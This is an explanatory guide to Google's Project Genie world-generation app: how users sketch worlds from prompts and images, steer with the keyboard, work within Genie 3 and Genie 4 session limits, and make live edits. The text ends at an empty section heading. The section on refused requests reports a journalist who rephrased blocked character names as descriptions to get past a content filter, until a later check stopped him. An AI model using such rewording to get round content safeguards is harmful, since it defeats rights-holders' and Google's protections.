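# How Project Genie's world sketching, exploration and remixing modes work

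## What Project Genie is and which models it runs on

Project Genie is a web app from Google in which a user describes a place and a character, then steers the character through the place while an AI model generates the view as video. Google opened it on 29 January 2026 as an experimental research prototype. The launch announcement, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026), described three modes. World sketching turns the user's words or pictures into a still preview of the world. World exploration lets the user move around in it. World remixing makes a new world out of an existing one.

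At launch, Project Genie generated video with Genie 3, a model from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Since 18 November 2026 the app has also offered its successor, Genie 4. The two models differ in sound, session length and what a user can change during a session, so a figure quoted for "Genie" is of little use without the model and date.

In Project Genie, the user describes a place and a character in separate text fields. McHugh-Johnson (2026), in *Create new worlds in Project Genie with these 4 tips*, suggests "an underwater scene with lots of coral" for the place and a goldfish for the character. At launch, according to the news site 9to5Google, the fields showed the questions "What does your world look like?" and "Is it a person, animal, object, or something else?" The user then picks a viewpoint, either through the fish's eyes or from outside and above, and the app shows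 a still image of the scene. The user can correct the image at this stage if, for example, the coral looks wrong.

Google's help page *Get started with Project Genie*, which covers the Genie 3 version, describes the remaining steps. The user clicks Next, waits a few moments, and the picture starts to move. The W, A, S and D keys move the fish, the spacebar makes it rise, and the arrow keys turn the camera. More reef is generated as the fish moves, rather than loaded from a scene made in advance. A progress bar at the top of the screen shows the time left. The swim ends after 60 seconds, and the user can download a video of it. The user can also revisit the world, but this generates it again from the same prompts, and Google warns that the results can differ.

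### What a world model is

Genie 3 and Genie 4 are world models, which predict how an environment changes, including in response to actions. The response to actions is the most important part of this definition, and Shlomi Fruchter and Jack Parker-Holder, who co-lead the development of Genie, explain it in an interview for Google's *Ask a Techspert*.

Fruchter starts from the language model, which learns to predict the next word and picks up a representation of language by doing so. A world model has a similar task with different material. It tries to predict what will happen next in the world, given the sequence of actions that an agent performs. (An "agent" here is whoever or whatever is acting: a person at a keyboard, or another AI system.) For a model that works in pictures, one can write the thing it has to estimate as

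p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ, c)

which reads: the probability of the next frame, given the frames so far (the x terms), the user's actions so far (the a terms) and the description of the world (c). Take away the a terms and what remains is a model that continues a video. With them, the same reef can unfold in many ways, depending on which keys the user presses. How Genie computes the next frame is a separate matter, which the definition leaves open.

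Fruchter adds that the "observation" a world model predicts could, in principle, be how something smells or feels to the touch. He and Parker-Holder were talking only about vision in that interview, which dates from the Genie 3 period. Genie 4 has since added sound.

The idea of a world model is older than Genie. Parker-Holder credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularising the term, and describes it as the first time anyone had trained a world model from a visual domain. His first example of a use for the Genie models is training AI agents, because letting them practise in the real world would be dangerous and costly. Engadget's *Google's Project Genie lets you create your own 3D interactive worlds* also reports that DeepMind first presented Genie 3 as a tool for agent training. Project Genie lets people explore the generated worlds themselves, though entertainment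 was not Google DeepMind's main reason for developing the models.

A world model is easy to mistake for several more familiar things because a few seconds of footage from any of them can look alike. Fruchter helps to separate them with an example in which the user bumps into a ball on the floor and it rolls away.

A video generator such as Google's Veo or OpenAI's Sora can produce a clip of a ball rolling away, but TechSpot, reporting on the launch, noted that such systems give the user no control once generation begins. A viewer who wanted to kick the ball to the left would have to write a new prompt and wait for a new clip. Genie responds to the user as it generates, which makes its task harder. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3* that generating an environment piece by piece is generally harder than generating an entire video, because inaccuracies tend to accumulate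 over time.

By contrast, a static 3D scene lets the user explore a place in which nothing moves. Two common techniques for making one are neural radiance fields (NeRFs), in which a neural network encodes the colour and density of each point in space, and Gaussian splatting, which builds the scene from many small coloured blobs. Both use an explicit 3D representation, so the user can walk around the ball, look at the back of it, leave the room and return to find it exactly where it was. In the basic form of either technique, though, the ball will never roll, because the representation records only what the place looks like and not what would happen in it.

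The comparison to a game engine, the software underneath most video games, misleads people most. A game engine keeps a list of objects, each with a shape and a position, and applies rules that programmers wrote. When the player hits a ball, the engine looks up the ball, applies the collision rule and stores the new position. The ball still exists when the player looks away because it remains in the list.

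Genie has no such list. Fruchter says that the model simulates everything "end to end, with no game engine running in the background". The ball rolls because the model learned in training what tends to follow a bump, and it generates frames in which the ball rolls. "When the model is doing a good job, it looks realistic," he says. Nobody had to write a rule for water, mirrors or light on a wooden floor, which is why a user can ask for nearly anything. But without rules or stored positions, nothing guarantees that the ball will roll or that it will still be there when the user turns around, because both depend on how well the model predicts.

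Genie 4 works the same way in this respect. *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that the developer version generates its output frame by frame without building lasting 3D assets, and that users cannot re-enter a session after it ends.

A run in Project Genie leaves the user with some prompts, a picture and a video, but no program that can be run again or repaired. This makes it different from vibe coding, in which a user describes a program in plain language and an AI writes it. On launch day, Android Authority's *Make a video game where you play as your own cat* (2026) called the app "basically vibe coding for 3D open-world games", which conveys how little skill the app demands but is wrong about what it produces. The same article acknowledges that the result is not a proper game, at least not one with any goals.

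### Which model does what

Google's launch announcement calls the app "powered by Genie 3, Nano Banana Pro and Gemini". Two of those names come with clear jobs.

Nano Banana Pro, Google's model for generating and editing images, makes the preview image, and Genie 3 generates the explorable video. According to Engadget, Genie 3 creates the world from the Nano Banana Pro image. Parker-Holder recommends giving Genie an image together with some text. In his example, the image is a photo of a dog on a beach, and the text explains that the sea is choppy. The text helps because a still photo is a poor guide to how the water should move.

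Rivas and colleagues list Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, as a component of Project Genie but don't say what it does. McHugh-Johnson mentions that users can ask the Gemini app, a separate product, to help reword a prompt before they paste it into Project Genie. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens Project Genie to US Gemini subscribers* attributes world sketching to "Nano Banana Pro and Gemini". That may well be right, since a language model would be a natural choice for expanding a five-word prompt into something an image model can use, or for screening out forbidden requests. But this is a guess, and Google's launch announcement supports only the claim that Gemini is one of the components.

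Genie 4 is much better documented. According to Google DeepMind's current product page, *Genie 4*, Gemini Omni (a Google model that creates video and other media from any kind of input) grounds the simulation in how the real world looks and behaves, while other Gemini models supply reasoning that helps keep it coherent. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, identifies one of these as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which breaks a user's request for a complicated event into smaller steps. It then monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it to keep those steps on track, and revises them if the user makes an unplanned change.

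This arrangement does not apply to the app as it launched in January 2026. That version did not let users type changes into a running world, so Gemini had no mid-run requests to break down as a planner.

### Who can use it, and at what price

At launch, the app was open to Google AI Ultra subscribers in the United States aged 18 or over. Ultra was Google's most expensive consumer plan and then cost $250 a month. A footnote to the announcement excluded subscribers to Ultra for Business. The app was still limited to the US on 3 March 2026, when McHugh-Johnson's tips appeared.

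On 19 May, Rivas, Herbert and Segaran (2026) announced in *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* that the app was gradually rolling out worldwide to eligible adults on the $200 Ultra plan. That month, Google cut the price of this existing top plan from $250 to $200 and introduced a $100 plan also named AI Ultra (Google, 2026). Its summary of the changes lists Project Genie only under the $200 plan. Google's help page says the app is for "Google AI Ultra subscribers" without distinguishing between the two plans, so anyone considering the $100 plan may want to confirm that it includes Project Genie before subscribing.

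Subscribers pay nothing extra to use the app. According to the help page, generating worlds does not use their AI credits because the app is still an early prototype. People without access can still browse the gallery of worlds that others have made.

On 18 November 2026, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available* that AI Ultra subscribers could use Genie 4 in the app and that subscribers to AI Pro, a lower tier, could join a waitlist. らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026), a Japanese news item that quotes sentences from Google's announcement in the original English, says that "eligible" Ultra subscribers could start that day. It is still unclear whether the $100 plan qualifies.

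### The versions so far

Genie 3's predecessors, Genie 1 and Genie 2, could generate new environments for AI agents but did not respond in real time.

- 5 August 2025: Google DeepMind previews Genie 3 to a small group of academics and creators. Parker-Holder and Fruchter present it as the laboratory's first world model to allow interaction in real time, at a resolution of 720p and 24 frames per second.
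- 29 January 2026: Project Genie opens, running on Genie 3. The app adds the editable preview image and limits each run to 60 seconds. It leaves out a few of the abilities that Google announced in August, among them the typed instructions that change a world during a run.
- 19 May 2026: The worldwide rollout begins, and users can start a world from Google Street View imagery of a real place in the US.
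- 27 October 2026: Google announces Genie 4, a date that comes from the Japanese site Keitai Watch, in ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、リアルタイムで世界を生成・操作できるAIモデル「Genie 4」発表* (2026). The new model generates sound along with the picture, including dialogue, and accepts typed changes while the world is running. Only trusted testers can use it at first.
- 18 November 2026: Genie 4 arrives in Project Genie. Genie 3 stays available and gets upgrades of its own, among them runs of up to three minutes, by 凤凰网's account. Google also adds a community gallery and an agent that helps users build their worlds.
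- 19 November 2026: Developers get Genie 4 through the Gemini API, the interface by which outside software calls Google's models, and through the company's AI Studio. Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) advertises 720p worlds with native audio and real-time controls, so the resolution is the same as in the Genie 3 preview fifteen months earlier.

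## World sketching: from a prompt to a preview image

World sketching covers everything the user does before the picture starts to move. This is the best stage for correcting mistakes, because editing the still image uses none of the run's time, which Genie 3 limited to 60 seconds at launch.

The steps below follow Google's help page for the Genie 3 version of the app, with differences for Genie 4 where Google has published them. At busy times, users wait in a queue and have 30 seconds to create the world once their turn comes, so it helps to write any prompt longer than a sentence elsewhere first and paste it in.

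The example throughout is a prompt from Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page that describes an empty rowboat on a lily pond. The prompt has two parts, headed "Environment" and "Character", which match the two text fields of the Genie 3 version. *Create your own worlds*, Google DeepMind's equivalent page for Genie 3, lists the same two core elements. Google DeepMind now says a Genie 4 world starts from "a single text description or image", but five of its example prompts, including the rowboat, still use the older two-part form.

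### Describing the place

The environment half of the rowboat prompt is one long phrase. It begins with the camera angle ("a direct top-down aerial view"), then describes calm water in dark emerald and navy, surrounded by round green lily pads, duckweed and bright-pink water lilies, all in "warm, dappled sunlight". A still picture can show nearly all of these details, and only "calm" relates to motion.

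McHugh-Johnson recommends including much the same things: specific details (such as whether the forest is lush or wintry, or the city bustling or empty), structures and objects, weather, and a general look, which can be photorealistic or closer to a cartoon or video game. The rowboat prompt doesn't specify a look, so a user who wanted the pond as a watercolour would have to add that to the prompt.

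According to Google DeepMind, Genie 3 bases each new frame partly on the world description, so the environment text still affects what appears after the boat leaves the part of the pond shown in the preview. This may be why some of the company's prompts emphasize style so heavily. One for a stained-glass landscape requires the grass, water, sky and clouds each to be glass or crystal, then rules out real grass, real water and a normal sky.

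That prompt is more than 200 words long, although Google DeepMind's *How to create effective prompts with Genie* recommends direct, simple language and short declarative sentences. Its examples vary widely in length. Another Genie 4 prompt consists only of "Royal Opera House show has just finished" for the environment and "A member of the audience" for the character. A prompt that short leaves the model to fill in the carpet, the crowd and the lighting, which is fine for a user who doesn't mind what they look like. It is hard to tell whether the longer prompts produce better results, because none of the examples comes in both a long and a short version.

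### Describing the character

The character is whatever the user steers, and it doesn't have to be alive. In the example, it is a small wooden rowboat of weathered brown planks, with three bench seats and nobody aboard. The character fields in Google DeepMind's other prompts include a watermelon and a long stream of pink satin that winds through a meadow.

The rowboat text also places the boat diagonally in the centre of the open water. A separate sentence reads, "The boat is still." The text has to specify this because a photograph of a motionless boat can be identical to one of a drifting boat.

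The prompt doesn't describe how the boat should move when the user presses a key. McHugh-Johnson suggests including this, along with any effect the character has on its surroundings. Her examples are a character that flies, rolls on wheels or runs backwards, and one that leaves a puff of smoke each time it hops. For the rowboat, the user might add, "The boat glides slowly, turns heavily and pushes the lily pads aside."

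Google Labs' *Interactive worlds. Generated in real-time* takes this much further. One of its characters is a cardboard box with two squat legs and no arms or face. The text gives the box a heavy walk, a vertical jump and a head-butt that shoves objects, and it specifies that the box presses into the wooden surface without sliding. The environment text lists objects on the workbench, such as a toy car, an ice cream cone and alphabet blocks, and adds that they are "distinct from the player character", presumably so that the keys move only the box.

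Some of the wording in these examples is less likely to work as written. Google Labs describes a shiba inu "with highly responsive controls". The phrase may well influence how the dog moves in the video, but it is very unlikely to shorten the delay between a key press and the picture. That delay depends on computers and network connections, and Google lists it among the app's known problems.

### Starting from a picture

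Users can make a world from text alone, which is easier if they have no particular picture in mind. Parker-Holder prefers to combine text with an image, and he told Google that his team often makes the images with Nano Banana. An image is especially useful for things that are hard to describe, like a child's favourite toy or a particular illustrator's way of drawing a street.

The text then serves a different purpose, as two of the Genie 4 prompts show. One starts with a reference image of a man playing a saxophone on a platform in a lake. The prompt makes the image the "exact first frame" and lists the details to keep, including the platform, a small twisted tree and a glowing amber sphere. The rest describes what a still image cannot contain: the man's breathing and finger movements, a camera that glides over the water independently of him, and the sound of wind and saxophone.

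The other begins with an illustrated city street. The image sets the drawing style, composition and colours. The text covers what lies outside the frame, because the camera should be able to turn into side streets that the illustration does not show. It also specifies that "not all cars should be taxis" and that the people should not look identical. These instructions read like corrections to earlier attempts in which the model filled the new streets with copies of what was in the picture, though Google DeepMind does not say so.

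These examples suggest using the picture for shapes, colours, positions and light, and the text for motion, sound (in Genie 4) and anything beyond the edge of the frame. For the rowboat, a picture could set the exact brown of the planks and the gaps between the lily pads, but the text would still have to say that the boat is still and describe how it turns.

For uploads, Google DeepMind recommends a clear, well-lit, high-quality image. In a third-person scene, the subject should be in the middle with room to move around it. McHugh-Johnson adds that enough background must be visible to define the environment. If the user can't control the character properly, Google suggests on its help page making the character centred and prominent. If the scene is realistic, Google also suggests turning it into "a more game-like version" and trying again.

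Users with several pictures can combine them into one before uploading it. Google's *7 tips to get the most out of Nano Banana Pro* recommends giving each image a role, such as one for the character's pose, one for the art style and one for the background. This advice is for the image model in general, not Project Genie specifically. Photographs of people are less certain to work, since Google applies extra precautions to them and to anything involving minors.

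### Choosing a viewpoint and a way of moving

In the Genie 3 version, the user clicks a button to choose a first-person view (through the character's eyes) or a third-person view (from outside). For Genie 4, Google DeepMind advises specifying the view in the prompt.

Both halves of the rowboat prompt specify an aerial view, so third person is the only choice that fits. It also lets the user see the gaps between the lily pads and steer for them. First person would put the camera near the bench seats, with the flowers close to eye level. That might make a lovely world, but the user would first need to remove the aerial view from the prompt so that it doesn't contradict the button.

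A first-person character description has to cover what users can see of themselves or their vehicle. In Google DeepMind's example of a balloon flight over Antarctica, the character text describes the leather-trimmed edge of the basket on the right of the frame, the padded poles, the rigging chains and the dark base of the balloon overhead. Another prompt, for a ride on a dragon, says repeatedly that the rider's face and body must never appear, and it specifically forbids drone shots and over-the-shoulder shots. The repetition is probably there because a single mention doesn't reliably keep the model in first person.

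The user also chooses how to move through the world. In the launch announcement, Rivas and colleagues listed walking, riding, flying, driving "and anything beyond". According to 9to5Google, users of the launch version included this in the environment description. The choice affects what a key press looks like on screen, but the keys are the same for a boat as for a dragon (see World exploration).

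### Checking and editing the preview

Once the text and viewpoint are set, the app shows the preview image. Google DeepMind recommends refining the prompt "until the framing looks right before stepping inside". With the rowboat, a user might check that the camera looks straight down, that there is a single empty boat with three seats, and that the boat has open water to move into. The open water is easy to overlook because a pond packed with lily pads can look good in the preview but leave little room to row.

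The user can correct the image by adding, changing or removing elements. For example, if the user chooses Change and types "make the water lilies white", the app should return the same pond and boat with white lilies. Genie 3 builds the world from this image, so after the user clicks Next, the boat should set off among white lilies.

The color of the flowers is less certain beyond the area shown in the preview. When the boat leaves that area, Genie 3 has earlier frames with white lilies and an environment text that still calls for bright-pink flowers. Google does not explain which prevails. The white flowers in view probably make new ones more likely to be white, but users can also edit their prompts at this stage, and changing the color in the text removes the conflict.

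It makes sense, then, to use the text for anything that recurs across the world, such as flowers, weather and building materials, and the image editor for things that occur once. Remove should get rid of a stray second boat, for example. An oar on the middle bench would also suit the image editor, since the boat remains in view throughout. But a picture of an oar won't make the boat move as if someone were rowing it, which would need a sentence in the character text.

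In the Genie 4 guide, Google DeepMind describes the preview slightly differently, as something the app generates for text prompts, with an uploaded image as the alternative. Someone who starts from a photograph in Genie 4 may therefore want to finish editing it before uploading it.

### Street View, panoramas and the agent

Instead of starting with an empty form, users can press the Roll the dice button for a surprise world or, since May 2026, use the Street View option to start from a real place. According to Rivas and colleagues, the user taps a Maps pin, picks the place, optionally selects a style and then describes a character. The "Ocean World" style puts the Golden Gate Bridge under the sea, surrounded by schools of fish. The "B&W film" style takes the Fort Worth Stockyards in Texas back to the 1920s, with saloons and vintage cars.

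In this mode, the location and the style supply most of what the environment text would otherwise describe. The world is only loosely connected to the real place. Rivas and colleagues promise a world whose "starting location" is tied to Street View imagery, so the model has to generate the next street corner. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that neither Genie 3 nor Genie 4 can simulate real locations with perfect accuracy, so a user who knows the neighbourhood should expect mistakes. The feature would be little use for the rowboat example, which needs a view from overhead, because Street View photographs are taken from roughly the height of a car.

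The November update that Rivas and Kumar announced added two more ways to start. One is the Project Genie agent, which lets the user build a world through conversation. For example, a user might start with "a boat on a pond" and add the overhead view, the pink lilies and the three seats over several messages. Users who struggle with wording no longer have to go to the Gemini app for help. The agent can also work on existing worlds, as described under World remixing.

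The other addition is that worlds running on Genie 3 can now start from a 360-degree panorama. An ordinary photograph shows only what was in front of the camera, so if the user turns around at the start, the model has to generate everything behind them from the text and its training. A panorama covers the full circle, so the model should have much less to fill in when the user turns on the spot. The panorama still doesn't show what was hidden from the camera, such as the back of a building or the room behind a closed door.

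### When the world departs from the sketch

Rivas and colleagues warned at launch that worlds might not always follow prompts or images closely. On its help page, Google says worlds may not look like the input image because Genie 3 is an early research model.

The preview helps users locate the fault. If it already contains two rowboats, the error arose before Genie 3 began, and the user can fix it in the text or the picture. If the preview is correct but a second boat appears after the user enters the world, editing the picture further is unlikely to help. The user can instead run the world again, since the result differs each time, or state the number in the prompt. In a Genie 4 prompt about axolotls, Google DeepMind specifies "exactly 2" of them, later adds "no more", and ends by saying not to mix animal species or add legs. Users can test how closely a finished world follows its prompt,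 as discussed in "How to judge a generated world, and where it fails".

Lettering is a more predictable weakness. For both Genie 3 and Genie 4, Google DeepMind warns that clear and legible text often appears only when it is in the world description. The preview may not reveal this weakness, because Nano Banana Pro is good at lettering and Google promotes it for posters and diagrams with "sharp, legible text". A name on the rowboat might therefore be crisp in the still image but become illegible once the boat moves. Adding a line such as "The word MARIGOLD is painted in white on the middle bench" (again an illustrative step) could help keep it legible. The prompt for the illustrated street avoids the problem by banning all visible lettering, including store signs, billboards and posters.

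### Refused requests and the Nintendo imitations

Project Genie sometimes fails to generate a world. Google's help page lists several possible reasons: the request may violate Google's prohibited use policy, too many people may be generating worlds at once, or the user may have picked a location that Street View grounding does not support. If high demand caused the failure, the same prompt may work later.

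Project Genie would not generate a world requested by Jay Peters, a journalist at The Verge who had access shortly before the launch. He wanted it to resemble Kingdom Hearts, a video game series that mixes Disney characters with others from Japanese games. His environment text named Donald, Goofy, Jack Skellington and Cloud Strife, and his character was a teenager with spiky brown hair and "a blade that is like a key". The prompt is included in his article, which also appears on Digitpatrox as *Google’s AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs*.

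Peters then replaced the names with descriptions. This time the app produced a preview image, with characters he called "dead ringers" for the originals, but it blocked him when he tried to enter the world. This suggests that the app screens a request more than once, and that a later check can block what an earlier one allowed.

Project Genie was less restrictive with Nintendo's games. Peters made explorable imitations of Super Mario 64, Metroid Prime and The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild. Kotaku described the Metroid world as an "odd amalgamation" of the third and fourth Metroid Prime games. In the Zelda world, a second copy of the hero, Link, appeared briefly, and Link opened a paraglider, which surprised Peters. He suggested that the model had probably learned this from the many videos in which players of that game jump and then glide. If he is right, a sketch that closely resembles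 something popular can produce behaviour that the user never described.

Peters asked Google why he had been able to generate worlds with Nintendo characters. Diego Rivas, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that Project Genie was a research prototype "designed to follow prompts a user provides" and that the company was "monitoring closely and listening to user feedback". He added that Google had trained Genie 3 "primarily on publicly available data from the web". His reply explains how the model could imitate Nintendo's games, but not why the app blocked the Disney characters and allowed Mario.

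Other outlets made firmer claims than the evidence supports. Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) asserted that Google had trained the model on billions of hours of YouTube footage, mostly without permission, but Rivas's statement does not mention YouTube. Kotaku declared the imitations illegal but cited no ruling or legal analysis. ScreenHub's *Google’s Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* reported that users were sharing clips with Mario, Link and Sega's Shadow the Hedgehog, and concluded that the app did not seem to have specific guardrails against copyrighted material. Peters's failed attempts at Kingdom Hearts count against that conclusion. The app had guardrails, but they covered only some characters.

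The restrictions on content also changed while Peters was testing them. Shortly before he published his article, Project Genie stopped generating worlds based on Super Mario 64, with a message that cited the "interests of third-party content providers". Whitwam (2026), in *Google Project Genie lets you create interactive worlds*, told readers to expect the restrictions to change, so a prompt that works one day may fail the next.

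## World exploration: controls, session length and changes made on the way

World exploration begins when the user clicks Next under the preview image. Google advises users to stay on the page while the world generates, because navigation starts automatically. When Project Genie launched, exploration was limited to 60 seconds, so anyone who switched to another tab could lose some of that time.

### The keys

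Google's help page gives three sets of controls for the Genie 3 version:

- W, A, S and D move the character. In most computer games, W is forward, S is back, and A and D are left and right.
- The arrow keys turn the camera.
- The spacebar makes the character jump or ascend.

These controls apply to every world and character. The samples from Google Labs include a parrot in a rainforest, a snowmobile in a city of ice, a surfboard and a cat on a robot vacuum. Holding W should make the parrot fly forward and the snowmobile accelerate, because the model generates motion that suits the character (see "How each frame is generated as the user moves").

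The drawback is that users have to learn during the run how each character handles. In one sample, a homemade speedway, users are invited to test how tightly the car can turn. There is no manual, and the same car may corner differently in the next run.

The spacebar has the least predictable effect. A dog should hop and a parrot should climb, but a vintage roadster's response is hard to guess unless the character text covers it. Google lists no key for going down. To get the parrot below the canopy, a user might tilt the camera downwards and press W, or stop climbing and see if the bird sinks.

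The spacebar can also reset the character. Google suggests pressing it to regain control if the character starts running backwards. There is no similar fix for slow responses.

### What the keyboard leaves out

Harper noted in *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie For AI-Generated Worlds, Try It Here* that the launch version accepted only these keys, no matter how the user had made the world. Players therefore could not use a gamepad, a limit that matters more for some characters than for others. To edge a boat forward, for example, a player can push a thumbstick halfway, but the W key has no halfway position.

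There is no key for picking up an object, opening a door or starting a conversation. Parker-Holder and Fruchter listed this "limited action space" among Genie 3's limitations in August 2025.

The character text can partly get around this. In the Google Labs prompt for the walking cardboard box, "the action command" triggers a head-butt, but Google's help page lists no action key. The spacebar is the most likely candidate, although the same prompt also gives the box a vertical jump. Anyone borrowing the idea might give the character one special move and no jump, so that the two don't use the same key.

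Sometimes the model performs an action that the user has no key for. Harper points out that Link's paraglider opened by itself in the Zelda imitation, for example, whereas the original game requires a button press. This is convenient for gliding, but a player who wants to fall has no obvious way to prevent it.

Project Genie also sets no goals and keeps no score. In an August 2025 experiment, Google DeepMind gave goals to SIMA, its AI agent for 3D environments, and SIMA pursued them by sending navigation actions to Genie 3. Genie 3 had no information about the goals and only generated what followed from each action. A person's goals are likewise not part of the simulation unless the person writes them into the prompt.

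A world can still contain things to do. The Google Labs samples include foxes to find with a flashlight, waves to catch, and rings to fly through on the way down a mountain, though the user has to keep count of the rings.

One of Google DeepMind's prompts for Genie 4 describes a ski run with digital arrows, route markers and "collectible coin-like targets". A user could presumably also ask for a coin counter in the corner, but it would be part of the generated picture, with no stored total behind it, so it might not go up when the skier hits a coin.

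It is less clear which inputs the app accepts with Genie 4. Google DeepMind used a keyboard and mouse for its Genie 4 recordings, so mouse control may have reached the app too. However, 凤凰网 mentions only keyboard control and typed instructions in the developer version, and Google's instructions for the Genie 3 app don't mention a mouse. The keyboard is therefore the safer input to rely on.

### How long a session lasts with Genie 3

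Google set the 60-second limit at launch partly to ration computing power. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had said in August 2025 that Genie 3 could support "a few minutes of continuous interaction". In *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator*, Fruchter said Google chose the shorter limit to bring the app to more users. During a session, he said, "there's a chip somewhere that's only yours". Shorter sessions free each chip sooner for another user.

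When the time ran out, the world stopped, wherever the character happened to be (see "World remixing" for what the user can do next).

The three-minute limit that replaced it in November also appears in AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026).

Three minutes is within the range that Google DeepMind gave for Genie 3, but it exposes a memory limit that the old 60-second cap mostly hid. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter, the model's visual memory goes back as far as one minute, which was enough to cover everything a user saw in a 60-second run. In a three-minute run, a user can leave a jetty after 20 seconds and return two minutes later, when it may no longer be in the model's memory.

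### Chained worlds

In November, Genie 3 gained another way to extend a visit, which AlternativeTo calls "world chaining". 凤凰网 also reports that users can link several worlds in a series. A user might swim across a coral reef and continue into a sunken city, each with its own description.

Neither outlet explains how one world leads to the next. The simplest method, though this is speculation, would be to start the second world from the last frame of the first, which would preserve the look of the character and its immediate surroundings. It is also unclear whether each world in the chain gets its own three minutes.

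Chaining should work better for one-way journeys than for round trips. Even if the transition from reef to city looks seamless, the reef may be gone or look different when the user returns.

### The conflicting figures for Genie 4

Four figures for Genie 4 are in circulation, and they measure different things:

- **Up to two minutes, 27 October 2026.** gen-ai.news' *Google’s Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (2026) gives this as the time for which the model can keep a scene consistent.
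- **Roughly two minutes, 27 October 2026.** In a separate article, gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026), the figure is the maximum length of an experience.
- **120 seconds, 20 November 2026.** 凤凰网, drawing on Google's developer documentation, reports this as the longest session that the Gemini API allows.
- **"Around a minute", early December 2026.** Google DeepMind's product page gives this as the amount of continuous interaction that Genie 4 currently supports.

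The developer documentation helps to reconcile them. According to 凤凰网, it also says that visual coherence and object persistence are best in the first 45 to 90 seconds. The API would then end the session at 120 seconds, and "around a minute" would be roughly how long the world is most coherent. On this reading, the claim of two consistent minutes is too generous.

Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* reported that Genie 2, an earlier model, could theoretically run for up to 60 seconds but often began to hallucinate well before that.

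Google DeepMind's figure may simply be out of date. The company announces on its page that Genie 4 is available in the app and the API, but another passage there still describes a preview for trusted testers. The company may have updated the availability without updating the list of limitations.

None of these sources gives Genie 4's time limit inside Project Genie. The app may use the API's 120 seconds, or Google may have set a shorter limit, as it did for Genie 3 at launch. Until Google publishes a figure, it makes sense to do anything important in the first minute.

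Both gen-ai.news articles describe Genie 4's two-minute limit as double Genie 3's. That was true of the app in October, when Google was limiting Genie 3 to one minute for capacity reasons. Three weeks later, Google raised Genie 3's limit to three minutes, so a user who mainly wants to explore for longer may be better off with the older model.

### Live edits

A live edit is a typed instruction that changes the world during a session. Parker-Holder and Fruchter introduced the idea for Genie 3 in August 2025 as "promptable world events", which could alter the weather or add objects and characters. They intended these "what if" scenarios partly for AI agents, which could use them to learn how to handle the unexpected. For example, someone could type an instruction to add a dog to an empty pavement while a simulated delivery robot is travelling along it.

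Rivas and colleagues did not include the ability to change a world during a run in the app at launch, so a user who decided halfway through that the forest needed snow had to add it to the prompt and start again.

The November update added live editing to the app. Rivas and Kumar announced real-time editing with Genie 4, and AlternativeTo lists "real-time events" among the additions to Genie 3. These are presumably the events Google DeepMind had shown fifteen months earlier.

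With Genie 4, users can change the weather, lighting and objects, add characters and move the camera. According to Google DeepMind's prompt guide, they can also direct a character's movement, ambient sounds and speech. This lets users type some actions that have no key, such as "The man picks up the lantern."

Parker-Holder and Fruchter warned that the character in Genie 3 does not necessarily carry out a prompted event itself, so it helps to say in the prompt who performs the action. If the user types only "The door opens", the door may open while the character stands several metres away.

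Some of Google DeepMind's starting prompts for Genie 4 appear to prepare the scene for a live edit. One describes a magician beside a large open box with a peacock inside. Another puts a wizard's wand in the user's hand, in a room full of porcelain animals that "remain frozen". Both appear under the heading "Direct complex events", but neither describes much of an event. An instruction to make the peacock disappear, or do something else, probably came later. Users can do the same by including the necessary objects from the start and requesting the event during the run.

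### An example: adding a blizzard

Suppose a user steers the rowboat to the edge of the open water in Genie 4's lily pond and types "A blizzard begins." According to 凤凰网, a typed change takes about one to two seconds to appear in the developer version.

Snow should then blow across the view as the warm light turns grey and the wind roughens the water. After a while, snow should collect on the bench seats and the lily pads. A blizzard would cause all of these effects, though the user didn't ask for them individually. If white specks drifted over a pond that stayed sunlit, the model would have added snowflakes without changing the weather.

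The boat should stay where the user left it, pointing the same way and with the same three seats. The gaps between the lily pads should stay in place, even if the pads are now white. The camera should still look straight down, and W should still move the boat. A change to any of these would be an error, even if the storm looked good.

For other details, more than one outcome would be reasonable. A blizzard might freeze the pond and strand the boat, or it might not. A user who wants to keep rowing could type "A blizzard begins, but the pond does not freeze."

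As with the white lilies, the original description may interfere with the change because it still includes "warm, dappled sunlight". If the sun comes back after 20 seconds, repeating the instruction may help.

Google DeepMind recommends asking for one clear action or scene change at a time. A user who has asked for snow and also wants a heron to land on the bow would do better to wait until the snow is falling properly before typing the second request. Google DeepMind also warns that details and objects drift more noticeably after several complex changes. If the user adds the heron, a second boat and a waterfall, for example, the first boat may lose a seat.

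Typing also takes time out of a short session. Someone who needs ten seconds to write a sentence has used a sixth of a one-minute run, assuming the clock keeps running during typing. Writing the edits beforehand and pasting them in may save time, if the app allows it.

### Gemini's help during a session

"A blizzard begins" is an easy instruction because everything can start at once. In one of Google DeepMind's harder examples, a robot arm dispenses liquid from a pipette into a lab plate, and the liquid triggers tiny electric sparks. The order matters here because the sparks should appear only after the liquid lands.

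Genie 4 relies on Gemini 3.8 Flash to plan such sequences. For example, if the user turned the camera away from the lab bench halfway through, Gemini might need to revise the remaining steps.

Gemini can also write the instructions. In a robotics experiment on Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page, Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's general-purpose models, writes a detailed plan for a task, then passes the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation runs. Gemini fills the role of a person making live edits, but it follows a plan prepared in advance.

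The same arrangement could let Gemini act as a guide in Project Genie, observing a user's run and suggesting a direction or triggering an event when little was happening. The robotics experiment shows that a Gemini model can direct a running world, but it did not test how well one would entertain a person exploring it.

### Sound and dialogue

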